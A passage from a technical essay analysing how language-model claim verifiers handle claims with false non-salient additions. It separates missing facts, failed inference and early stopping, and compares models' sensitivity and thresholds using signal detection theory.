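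They could also be far too high, because the adversarial negatives may be harder even for a verifier that checks every constraint. The hypothetical careful verifier checks all four constraints of a claim and rejects about 91% of the standard negatives. If it accepts a contradicted constraint 30% of the time, instead of 10%, when it has to combine several lines of evidence, it will reject only about 74% of the adversarial negatives. This result resembles that of Gemini 3.0 Flash on SCITAB. The simple formula would give a shortcut rate of 19% of claims, although the hypothetical verifier never took the shortcut.

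This alternative is plausible because Liu and colleagues designed the adversarial negatives to require several pieces of evidence, and they argue that models can't reliably combine those pieces. If they are right, this would explain at least part of the drop even if the models took no shortcut.

Verifiers can also miss errors that the shortcut should catch. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) tested models on claims where a number had been changed in both value and format, such as "3.5%" replaced with "six percent". Such a number is often the main point of a claim. When the change made a true claim false, a small model trained on altered claims reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for commercial models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The suggested explanation is that models match the wording of the claim to the wording of the evidence. A verifier with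 that weakness could also do worse on adversarial negatives, whose wording stays close to true observations.

How false claims are constructed can also affect scores. *ChainCheck* (2026) examines tests of whether a set of evidence is sufficient, in which the negative examples are made by editing the evidence. It compares matched versions to measure how much of a model's score comes from responding to traces of the edit rather than to the missing information. The standard and adversarial negatives also have different origins. If the minimal edits used to make SCITAB's standard negatives leave awkward sentences that verifiers tend to reject, those claims will be easier for a reason unrelated to salience. The control with 50 lengthened claims per domain was too small to rule out a modest effect of this kind.

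A drop is therefore evidence for the shortcut, and the evidence is stronger the better the tester has ruled out other explanations. The safest comparison uses only claims that a single piece of evidence refutes, like the two false scores for sparse-TVmax, because a careful verifier has no obvious reason to do worse when the false score is in the addition.

### Model size and temperature

Liu and colleagues tested how the gap changes with size within the Qwen3 family, using models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, with vision models for the charts. The models reasoned before answering, and the temperature was 0.6. Among the smallest models, accuracy on standard negatives rose steeply with size, while accuracy on adversarial negatives was much lower. Accuracy on adversarial negatives improved in the larger models but remained lower than on standard negatives.

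On NLI4CT, Qwen3 at 32 billion parameters scored 93.6% on the standard negatives and 73.4% on the adversarial ones. This gap of 20.2 points was wider than that of any commercial model on the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini had a gap of only 11.7 points, but it also scored 73.4% on the adversarial negatives. Qwen3's gap was larger because it did better on the standard ones. On SCITAB the gap at 32 billion parameters was narrower, and on SciVer increasing model size brought only limited gains.

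The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a large gap at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next word, and no gap at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it rejected 86.5% of SCITAB's standard negatives but only 27% of the adversarial ones. No other published result comes as close to the pure shortcut, and the simple formula puts the model's use of the shortcut at 69%. The gap at temperature 0 shrank steadily with model size, from 59.5 points to 8.0 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

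Liu and colleagues explain the large gap at temperature 0 by saying that small models strongly tend to accept claims. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same model rejected most of the standard negatives. They suggest that at temperature 1, random choices sometimes lead the model to reject a claim correctly. That is plausible, but it undermines the other half of Proposition 3. The model with 0.6 billion parameters shows no drop at temperature 1, but if that is because its answers have become erratic, it hasn't started to check every constraint. Its result is also an exception to their statement that adversarial accuracy was lower at every size and temperature.

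Liu and colleagues chose 0.6 as the main temperature for Qwen3 partly because it produced a stable pattern in which accuracy rose with model size. Choosing a setting after seeing the results tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is. The commercial models all ran at temperature 1, which they consider less reliable for small models. They report no results for the commercial models at other temperatures, so it is unknown whether those gaps would grow at a lower temperature.

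A tester should run the verifier at the temperature it will use in practice. Lowering the temperature to make the results steadier changes the behaviour under test, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against it. Averaging several answers to each claim makes the results steadier without changing that behaviour.

### Later models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this test on newer models. The closest results for those models come from other tests, in which the position of the error is unknown.

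When Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, they told Astra to mark a claim as unsupported if any materially important part was missing, contradicted or too broad. Astra still accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, or 14.1%, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 20%. It ran at low reasoning effort and used no internal reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims, but at high effort it still accepted 13.1% of the unsupported ones. Some of the accepted claims may have been mislabeled, which is fairly common in such collections. In the other cases, Astra accepted an unsupported claim despite being told to consider every important part. It may have missed a false addition or misjudged the main assertion.

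*SciTrue* (2026) describes an entry to a competition on checking scientific claims. The system combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and reached 96.2% accuracy on pairs of claims in the competition's development set, partly by using the pairing. A verifier that receives a single claim has no second claim to compare it with, and a false qualification may be much easier to notice next to a version without it.

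## Finding where the check breaks down: missing facts, failed inference or early stopping

A verifier that accepts a claim with a false addition could have gone wrong in any of three ways:

- Missing fact: it never found the fact that contradicts the addition.
- Failed inference: it found the relevant facts but didn't combine them into the conclusion that contradicts the addition.
- Early stopping: it stopped once the prominent part of the claim checked out, and never tested the addition.

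Only a verifier that stops early is checking just the most prominent part of the claim. When the problem is missing facts or failed inference, the verifier tries to check the whole claim and fails, so telling it to check every constraint is unlikely to help.

The score on adversarial negatives can't separate these explanations. Suppose that a verifier tests the addition with probability $t$, then finds the facts it needs with probability $f$, and then combines them correctly with probability $g$. If it accepts the claim whenever one of these steps fails, the share of adversarial negatives it rejects is

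$$a_A = t \times f \times g$$

Gemini 3.0 Flash's 74% on SCITAB could mean that it tests the addition 74% of the time and makes no other mistake, or that each step succeeds about 90% of the time. To find out, a tester has to change something that affects one step more than the others. The explanations make different predictions about the accuracy on false claims:

| Change to the test | Missing fact | Failed inference | Early stopping |
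|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the lines that contradict the addition | Rises | Little change | May rise a little |
| State the conclusion that follows from those lines | Rises | Rises | May rise |
| Bury those lines in a longer document | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Use an addition that a single line refutes | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Submit the false addition as a claim by itself | Little change | Little change | Rises |

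The change in the last row tests the shortcut most directly, because a verifier that rejects the addition when it is presented alone can evidently find the facts and combine them. Liu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the first two rows.

### Giving the verifier part of the reasoning

They had made each false claim by corrupting one node of a reasoning graph, so they had the true version of every node. Eight commercial models judged the adversarial negatives with the evidence alone, then with the graph's five observations added, then with the context nodes as well, and finally with the interpretation nodes too. The accuracies appear only in a plot, but the text describes the pattern:

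| Added to the evidence | NLI4CT | SCITAB | SciVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | No clear change | Slight rise | Fall |
| Observations and context | Some gain | Some gain | Some gain |
| Full graph | Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | Back to the level without a graph |

On the SciVer charts, the observations lowered the models' performance, and even the full graph only brought it back to where it had started. The gain from context was therefore presumably a partial recovery from that drop.

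Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have the facts and can follow the reasoning when someone supplies it, but can't combine the facts themselves. The models' success with the full graph only weakly supports this, because the graph contains the answer. In the trial example, it includes the true sentence about nationality that the false claim reverses. In the table example, a context node states that one TVmax configuration has the best score and that the others don't. A model that receives either sentence only has to notice that the claim conflicts with it.

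All three explanations predict that a verifier will do better if the evidence includes a sentence that directly contradicts the constraint added to the claim. The sentence supplies both the missing fact and the inference. It could even help a verifier that checks only the most salient constraint, because salience depends on the evidence. The contradiction may make the added constraint the most salient one, and the verifier would then check it and reject the claim.

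The experiment also lacks a control. Liu and colleagues report results only for false claims, so a graph that made models reject more claims of every kind would look like a success. Running the same four conditions on true claims would show whether the graph also makes models reject more of those.

The null result for the observations is more informative, but its meaning depends on whether they include the facts that refute the false claim. They may not, because GPT-5-mini chose them to fit the *true* claim. In the trial example, one observation refutes the false claim by itself. But the observations for the table leave out the rows for boxes alone, and those for the chart would not help a verifier that overlooked the other eight noise levels.

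If most observations resemble those for the chart, the null result is almost uninformative. If most resemble those for the trial, it counts against the missing-fact explanation. It also counts against failed inference, because there is almost nothing to combine. Early stopping would then be the best explanation, but Liu and colleagues chose a different one.

A tester could resolve this by sorting the false claims into those that one observation refutes, those that several refute together, and those that none refute. If the verifier is failing at inference, the observations should help it with claims that one observation refutes but not with those that require several.

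Liu and colleagues suggest that the observations lowered accuracy on charts because verbal descriptions interfere with reading an image. It is at least as plausible that the observations misdirected the model, since the published ones all point it to the one noise level where the claim is right.

### What studies of multi-step questions add

Researchers who study multi-step questions have used more precise pointers to try to separate finding facts from combining them. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on questions from MuSiQue and from NeoQA, a set about fictional news events. For each question, they gave the models 18 documents, two of which were needed for the answer. In one condition, the prompt named those two documents.

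When the needed documents were in the last third of the prompt, naming them raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points. Accuracy also depended on whichever document was harder to find. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of questions correctly when both documents were in the first third, but only 21.5% when one was in the first third and one in the middle, and 18.7% when both were in the middle. Zhang, Meng and Collier conclude that these models fail mainly at finding evidence, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' account. Naming the wrong documents lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but not on NeoQA.

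However, failed inference could still explain many of the errors in Zhang, Meng and Collier's own results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 23.3% on MuSiQue with all 18 documents and 40.5% with only the two it needed. Removing the search gained about 17 points, but the model still missed most questions. Some of these misses reflect strict marking, since a looser standard would add roughly 8 to 15 points. The researchers also acknowledge that naming two documents out of 18 makes combining them easier, so the gain is an upper limit on what better finding could achieve.

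Both studies may be right about their own material. A table or a list of eligibility criteria is much shorter than 18 documents, so a verifier is less likely to overlook something in it. The studies also used different models. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length before answering, it did at least as well with 18 documents as with two. Liu and colleagues tested larger commercial models, which should find a line in a short text even more easily.

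A model can also find a fact and still fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the evidence and the question, and separately had models recite the evidence word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one), Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. The reasoning graphs add only eleven short statements, so length probably explains little of the result with observations. Length could matter for a verifier that reads whole trial reports.

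The closest study in subject matter is *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which tested models on multi-step science questions. On average, in 87.3% of wrong answers, the model had retrieved the evidence for the final answer at some point but hadn't used it correctly. GPT-5 was more prone than other models to miss the evidence altogether. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), even DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes took the right number of steps but got part of the chain wrong. Several models in that study also often kept adding steps after they should have finished.

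Other work isolates the combining step more cleanly but is less closely related to verification. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about invented people. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed to combine two of them when they had to answer without writing out steps. Training on combined facts helped only with people who had appeared in such combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model can retrieve the linking fact internally and then not use it in later layers. A claim verifier is given the facts and can write out its steps, so it avoids much of this difficulty.

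Failed inference is thus a weakness of language models and a plausible cause of some wrong acceptances. None of these studies used claims with a false addition, so we can't use them to estimate how many wrong acceptances it causes.

### Scoring the written reasoning

If a verifier stops early, the addition should be missing from its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues looked for this in the reasoning that three models wrote on NLI4CT. They had a judge model score each piece of reasoning, or trace, from −2 to +2 on each of four dimensions, then converted the total to a 0–100 scale.

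| Dimension | −2 | +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint enumeration | Checks one prominent constraint | Lists every constraint before checking any |
| Non-salient coverage | Stops at the salient constraint | Checks the other constraints too |
| Evidence boundary | Accepts because the claim fits locally | Rejects when the claim goes beyond the evidence |
| Verdict warrant | Notes gaps but accepts | Reaches a verdict that follows from all the gaps |

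These are the average scores on the adversarial negatives:

| Model | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 92.3 | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.4 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, open-world prompt | 92.0 | 63.6 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, closed-world prompt | 93.9 | 63.4 | 87.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 89.2 |

(The original table labels both prompted versions of Gemini as open-world, but the text quotes the second set of figures as the closed-world results.)

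Liu and colleagues take the lower scores of the wrong traces as a sign that these traces end at the salient constraint. But the verdict also affects the score. "Verdict warrant" depends on it by definition, and the descriptions of "evidence boundary" also mention accepting and rejecting. If the four dimensions have equal weight, a trace that loses two points on each of these two dimensions will score 25 points lower overall, even if it lists and checks the same constraints. The actual differences between correct and wrong traces are 21 to 31 points.

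The wrong traces also score too high for early stopping to be the likely explanation. A trace that checked one constraint and stopped should score near 0, but the wrong traces average 63 to 71, above the scale's midpoint of 50. If they all got the minimum for verdict warrant, they would need about 85% of the available points on the other three dimensions to average 63. These scores suggest that the models check a good deal and then reach the wrong conclusion, unless the judge is generous.

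Liu and colleagues also report that the average scores independently reproduce the ranking of the three models by accuracy, but the scores depend on accuracy because a model with more correct verdicts has more of the high-scoring traces. If every model scored 92 on correct traces and 65 on wrong ones, the averages would be 85.0 for Gemini, 87.9 for GPT-5-mini and 88.3 for Sonnet, each within a point of the published figure. Among correct traces alone, the three models' average scores differ by less than a point.

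Correct traces scored lower on standard negatives, at 83 to 89. Liu and colleagues infer that compositional claims prompt more thorough checking. The scores are also lower because a verifier can correctly reject a claim as soon as it finds one false constraint, but it then loses points under the rubric for not listing the rest.

How well the judge applies the rubric is also uncertain. One person scored 50 traces without seeing the judge's scores, and the rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.43 for correct traces and 0.53 for wrong ones. The sample kept the overall proportion of correct to wrong traces, so if a fifth of the traces were wrong, the 0.53 is based on only about ten traces and could easily be due to chance.

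The correlation for all the traces together was lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of scores. That is odd because combining the two groups should have raised the correlation if the human, like the judge, had scored correct traces much higher than wrong ones. The gap between the human's scores for the two groups may have been smaller than the judge's.

Two other studies suggest ways to improve the method. To avoid bias, *Brittlebench* (2026) removed the final answer from the reasoning before giving it to the judge. The judge's scores on different dimensions correlated at 0.9 or higher, so the researchers used a single overall score. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, which affected every judge to some extent. Anyone using the scale from −2 to +2 should therefore also score a sample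 of traces with the numbers reversed.

Even perfect scores would measure only what the model wrote. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models answered two-step questions correctly but failed the question for the first step in up to 33% of cases when the documents were in different languages, so they must have reached those answers in some other way. A verifier could likewise write out a check of every constraint but base its verdict on something else, or test a constraint without mentioning it.

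### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, separate finding evidence from using it by recording what happens at each stage. Their system searches a store of passages and gives up to eight to a model, which returns a verdict. Automatic rules then check the verdict and can replace it with "not enough information". The researchers check whether the passages that human annotators relied on reached the model, and they save the model's verdict before the rules apply.

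They tested 293 claims with one open model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5. The claims came from FEVER, its adversarial successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. In the first condition, the stores contained only evidence that annotators had used, so it was easy to find. Such evidence existed for 228 claims, and the system delivered all of it for 226. It still made 62 errors on these 228 claims, and 56 of those were wrong verdicts given when all the evidence was present.

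The researchers looked most closely at 34 claims that annotators had marked as supported or refuted and the system had marked as "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these cases the model itself declined to decide. In the other 18 it gave a different verdict, and a rule replaced it. Some of the 15 resemble failed inference. For example, the model had two counts but didn't divide one by the other to check a percentage. In others it seemed to apply a stricter standard than the annotators, as when it wouldn't conclude from a description of a film as science fiction that the film wasn't horror. (Another language model proposed these finer categories, and nobody checked them independently.)

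These errors come from too much caution, whereas the shortcut makes a verifier accept claims too easily. In a test with two verdicts, the closed-world rule would wrongly reject the seven true claims among the 33 and correctly reject the 26 false ones. The open-world rule would wrongly accept those 26. Any false claims that the system marked as supported are among the other 23 wrong verdicts on complete evidence, which the detailed audit doesn't cover. The study therefore shows that a verifier can fail even with complete evidence, but not that it fails by skipping constraints.

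A model's verdict does not always follow from the reasoning in its trace. In five of the 18 overruled verdicts, the model concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false but entered "supported" in the verdict field. When ten models judged identical sets of passages, eight gave some verdicts that contradicted their own assessments of the passages. A tester who saved only the verdicts could mistake these contradictions for early stopping.

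The main source of error changed when Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with all of Wikipedia and large collections of web pages. Of 90 errors on claims with annotated evidence, 65 involved evidence that was missing from the store or that the search hadn't found, and only 20 occurred with the evidence apparently complete. The model also did worse on the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". It classified 49 of them correctly with the small stores but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, and nearly all its errors were verdicts of "supported" or "refuted". This could be a form of the shortcut, in which the model treats a page on the right subject as enough to decide the claim, but nobody checked whether the new passages justified those verdicts.

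In a test of the shortcut, the tester supplies the evidence, so the contradicting lines always reach the verifier, but this doesn't show whether the verifier found them. For each false claim that the verifier accepts, the tester can run two more queries separately. In the first, the tester asks the verifier to quote every line that bears on the addition, and in the second, the tester submits the addition as a claim by itself. If the verifier can't quote the contradicting lines, the likely cause is a missing fact. If it quotes them but accepts the addition, the inference failed. If it quotes them and rejects the addition, early stopping is the best explanation, although separate queries show only what the verifier can do when asked, not what it did the first time.

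Each query needs several runs. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated one condition with identical requests and the temperature at zero, the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Without repeats, a tester will blame early stopping for some acceptances when the verifier's verdict on those claims varies from run to run.

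## Separating a lenient threshold from weak reasoning

A verifier can also accept a false claim because it requires too little evidence. Two verifiers may find and combine facts equally well, but one accepts a claim when the evidence looks favourable and the other only when it looks conclusive. The first will accept more adversarial negatives and more true claims. Instructing the first to be stricter could make it behave like the second, but a stricter threshold won't help a verifier that can't tell true claims from false ones. Liu and colleagues argue that model families differ in this threshold and not in their ability to reason. Their published figures support this for two of the eight commercial models, but not for all eight.

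### Two rates and a curve

A single accuracy figure can't distinguish a lenient threshold from weak reasoning. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that decide when to call a software tool. Their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely calls the tool even when it should, and the other calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

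A test of a verifier should record the share of true claims it accepts (the true acceptance rate, $H$) and the share of false claims it accepts (the false acceptance rate, $F$). Making the verifier more lenient raises both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $H$ against $F$ for every possible threshold. A lenient verifier and a strict one of equal ability sit at different points on the same curve, while a more able verifier has a higher curve.

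Signal detection theory reduces the two rates to one number for ability and one for the threshold. It assumes that each claim gives the verifier some amount of favourable evidence, and that the verifier accepts the claim if the amount exceeds its threshold. The amounts for true and false claims follow two normal distributions with the same spread. The sensitivity index, $d'$, is the distance between their centres in units of that spread, and the criterion, $c$, gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

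$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal distribution below which a share $p$ of the distribution lies, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A verifier that can't distinguish true claims from false ones has a $d'$ of 0. A positive $c$ means the threshold is strict, and a negative $c$ means it is lenient.

Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 86.1% of the true claims from NLI4CT and rejected 73.9% of the adversarial negatives. So $H = 0.861$ and $F = 1 - 0.739 = 0.261$, which gives

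$$d' = z(0.861) - z(0.261) = 1.085 - (-0.640) = 1.73$$

and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.085 - 0.640) = -0.22$. The same calculation for all eight commercial models gives the following:

| Model | True claims accepted (%) | Adversarial negatives accepted (%) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 11.3 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.7 | 15.3 | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2 | 17.7 | 1.93 | −0.04 |
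| o4-mini | 86.1 | 23.2 | 1.82 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7 | 13.8 | 1.79 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.2 | 15.3 | 1.74 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1 | 26.1 | 1.73 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3 | 26.6 | 1.19 | 0.03 |

With about 200 claims of each kind, the 95% interval for each $d'$ is roughly ±0.3.

### Five prompts for one model

To see whether instructions could move the threshold, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.0 Flash five different prompts. From the most lenient result to the strictest, they were:

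1. Open-world with decomposition: break the claim into minimal subclaims, fail a subclaim only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it, and accept the claim if none fails.
2. Open-world: decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but don't reject it for missing evidence alone.
3. Baseline: decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Closed-world: accept the claim only if the evidence explicitly supports every part, and count missing support against it.
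5. Closed-world with decomposition: break the claim into minimal subclaims and reject it if any of them lacks full support.

The stricter prompts made Gemini reject more adversarial negatives but also more true claims, and the five results formed a smooth curve. Even under the strictest prompt, Gemini did worse on adversarial negatives than it had on standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no special prompt, fell on the same curve near the strict end. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models reason equally well and that prompting can't overcome the limits of that reasoning.

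A perfect verifier would have given the same verdicts under all five prompts, because the two acceptance rules differ only on constraints that the evidence doesn't mention, and the test claims aren't supposed to contain any. Gemini's verdicts changed either because the prompts made it more or less likely to accept claims in general, or because some claims do contain such constraints. The word "explicitly" may also matter, because checking a true claim about a table often requires a subtraction or a comparison, and a model could reasonably reject such a claim as not explicitly supported.

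Decomposition had opposite effects under the two rules. If Gemini's main fault were skipping constraints, listing them should have helped it find contradictions under the open-world rule too. Instead, the open-world prompt with decomposition gave the most lenient result of the five. This counts against early stopping as the main cause, but it isn't decisive because the two open-world prompts also differ in wording. The plain one asks whether the evidence supports the claim, while the one with decomposition asks only for explicit contradictions.

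The coordinates of the five points appear only in a plot, but some can be estimated from the scores that a judge model gave Gemini's written reasoning on NLI4CT. The average score for all traces is the average of the scores for correct and wrong verdicts, weighted by the share of each, so accuracy can be calculated from these three averages. This calculation reproduces the published accuracies for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost exactly, but for Gemini with the baseline prompt the result is 1.4 points too high on adversarial negatives.

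By this estimate, Gemini rejected about 74% of the adversarial negatives with the open-world prompt, 75% with the baseline and 78% with the closed-world prompt. The lowest and highest rates differ by only about eight claims out of 203. The closed-world prompt helped more with standard negatives, raising the estimated rejection rate from 86% to 92%, so it slightly widened the over-acceptance gap. It also left Gemini well short of Claude's 86% on adversarial negatives. If prompting can bring Gemini to Claude's position on this benchmark, most of the improvement must come from decomposition.

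Other models may respond more or less strongly. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had open models check solutions to math problems. A strong instruction to be lenient lowered the rate at which Ministral-3-14B wrongly flagged correct solutions by 13.9 percentage points. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the reduction was only 1.8 points, which could have been chance.

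In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's main experiment, the threshold moved without any instruction. Before a model checked a solution, its context contained an exchange in which it had checked and repaired a different one. The model then became more lenient in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings. The change in $c$ was statistically significant in 13 of them, and the change in $d'$ was not significant in any. Mazaheri and Mazaheri warn against concluding that ability stayed the same, because with independent samples the standard error of a change in $d'$ is exactly twice that of a change in $c$. The same caution applies to Gemini's five prompts, where ability could have changed modestly even though the points appear to lie on one curve.

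### Do the model families share a curve?

On NLI4CT, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have nearly equal values of $d'$, 1.73 and 1.79. If Gemini became strict enough to accept only 13.8% of the adversarial negatives, as Claude does, the theory predicts that it would accept about 74% of the true claims, close to Claude's 75.7%. Their $d'$ values on standard negatives are also fairly close, at 2.19 and 2.08. These results are consistent with a shared curve for this pair, although given sampling error, the real difference in $d'$ could be up to about 0.4 in either direction.

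GPT-5.4 fits less well. At its false acceptance rate of 11.3%, Gemini should accept about 70% of the true claims, and GPT-5.4 accepts 80.2%. On NLI4CT alone, the difference in $d'$ between them is 0.33 ± 0.41, so it could be chance. Averaged over the three benchmarks it is 0.31 ± 0.23, which is harder to dismiss. Without SciVer, where the scores may include test claims that the reviewer had rejected, it is 0.30 ± 0.30. (These intervals treat the two models' results as independent. The models judged the same claims, so the true intervals are probably somewhat narrower.)

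GPT-4o-mini clearly has a lower curve. Every other model in the table accepted more true claims and fewer adversarial negatives than it did. Models on the same curve could differ this way only by chance, because a stricter threshold lowers both rates. GPT-4o-mini's $d'$ is 0.54 ± 0.39 below Gemini's on NLI4CT. GPT-5.4 likewise accepted more true claims and fewer adversarial negatives than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all three benchmarks, although the margins were small. The general claim about model families is therefore supported by only one pair of models, and the figures for the others suggest that ability differs as well.

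These values of $d'$ depend on the assumption that the evidence for true and false claims has the same spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption with three small open models that answered trivia questions, and it failed in every condition. When he plotted $z(H)$ against $z(F)$, the slope was between 0.52 and 0.84 in most conditions, whereas equal spreads would make it 1. With a slope of $s$, the corresponding measure of sensitivity is

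$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\big(z(H) - s\,z(F)\big)$$

(Cacioli's printed formula attaches $s$ to $z(H)$ instead, which doesn't match his definition of $s$.) A slope of 0.6 would give Gemini 3.0 Flash 1.78, Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.64 and GPT-5.4 1.91 on NLI4CT. Gemini and Claude would still be close, but GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini would shrink to 0.13. GPT-5.4's advantage over Claude on both rates doesn't depend on the assumption.

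A tester can avoid the assumption by measuring the whole curve. Cacioli sorted each model's answers by the probability the model assigned them, and each cut-off on that probability gave one point on the curve. The same method works for any verifier that returns a probability with its verdict. The area under the curve measures ability without assuming normal distributions, and the tester can check whether two verifiers have the same curve.

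Even a shared curve wouldn't prove that only the threshold differs, because a verifier that skips constraints more often will also accept more true claims and more false ones. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early on an extra 14% of claims and accepted all of them, it would accept 26% of the adversarial negatives, as Gemini does, and 79% of the true claims. Gemini accepts 86% of the true claims, so a more lenient threshold explains Gemini's results better, but the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points.

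The two causes may also be hard to separate inside a model. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how strictly open models checked mathematical solutions by adding a fixed quantity to their internal states at paragraph breaks. Applied everywhere, the change made models better at either catching errors or accepting correct solutions but worse at the other, as moving a threshold would. But it also affected the written checks. In one example, Qwen3-8B repeated a wrong sum and accepted it before the change, but redid the arithmetic and found the mistake afterward. A setting that seems to move a threshold may therefore partly control how thoroughly a model checks.

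### Why Claude rejects more true claims

Liu and colleagues attribute the Claude models' smaller gaps to safety training, which can make a model refuse harmless requests. In their account, this training made the models more likely to reject any claim, without changing their ability. This explanation fits the results on SciVer, where both Claude models accepted only 52.6% of true claims.

They didn't test this explanation, which would require comparing a model before and after safety training. The values of $c$ also give little reason to single out Claude, because GPT-5.4 is about as strict on all three benchmarks (0.18, 0.33 and 0.51, compared with 0.20, 0.29 and 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). If safety training is responsible, it must have had a similar effect on GPT-5.4 and a much weaker one on Gemini 3.0 Flash.

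Claude models don't err towards rejection on every task either. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a computer task has been completed, places a Claude Haiku model among the strict judges, along with GPT-5.2. But in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked whether answers contained certain required elements, and it mostly erred by accepting answers it should have rejected. If safety training had made the model cautious in general, it should have erred towards rejection there too, unless something about the task outweighed that caution.

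A model may be biased toward one answer word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 open models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "no" meant the tool should be used. Most models remained cautious about using the tool, but in four the apparent caution came almost entirely from a bias toward answering "no". The verifiers in the scientific tests had to answer "feasible" or "infeasible", so a bias toward "infeasible" would look like a strict threshold. Reversing the question would show whether the verifiers have this bias.

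Training after the initial phase can also change a model's ability. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six open models with their further-trained versions. Further training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average when the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, but it improved several models' answers when they judged whether negated statements were true. This training covered much more than safety, so the results don't show what safety training did to Claude.

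### Matching the true claims

All the $d'$ values above compare adversarial negatives with ordinary true claims from the benchmarks. But Liu and colleagues report that models accepted compositional true claims more often than ordinary ones, so part of the over-acceptance gap may come from a shift in threshold.

Gemini 3.0 Flash has a $d'$ of 2.19 on standard negatives and 1.73 on adversarial ones. If it accepted 94% of compositional true claims, instead of the 86.1% it accepted of ordinary ones, its $d'$ on compositional claims would also be 2.19. A more lenient threshold would then explain its 12.7-point gap without any loss of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would need to accept 84%, compared with 75.7% of ordinary true claims. Liu and colleagues chart only the average acceptance rate for compositional true claims across models, so we can't tell how close each model came to the rate it would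 need.

A test set that pairs each false claim with a matched true one avoids the problem, because the tester can compute $d'$ from the pairs. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that check whether answers rely on outdated documents. It subtracts the share of matched correct answers that a model wrongly flags from the share of faulty answers that it catches. A model that merely flags more of everything scores no higher.

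### Choosing an operating point

Two verifiers with the same $d'$ can differ greatly in usefulness, because accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one do different amounts of harm. Suppose a user has 1,000 claims, of which 200 contain a hidden false condition, and the models make errors at the same rates as they did on NLI4CT. Gemini 3.0 Flash would accept about 52 of the 200 false claims and reject 111 of the 800 true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept about 28 of the false claims and reject 194 of the true ones.

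Choosing Claude therefore avoids about 25 wrong acceptances at the price of 83 more wrong rejections. It is the better choice if a wrong acceptance costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a wrong rejection. The table gives the total cost of the errors, with the cost of a wrong rejection set at 1:

| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rejecting every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
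| 1 | 163 | 222 | 800 |
| 3.4 | 289 | 288 | 800 |
| 10 | 633 | 470 | 800 |
| 30 | 1,677 | 1,022 | 800 |

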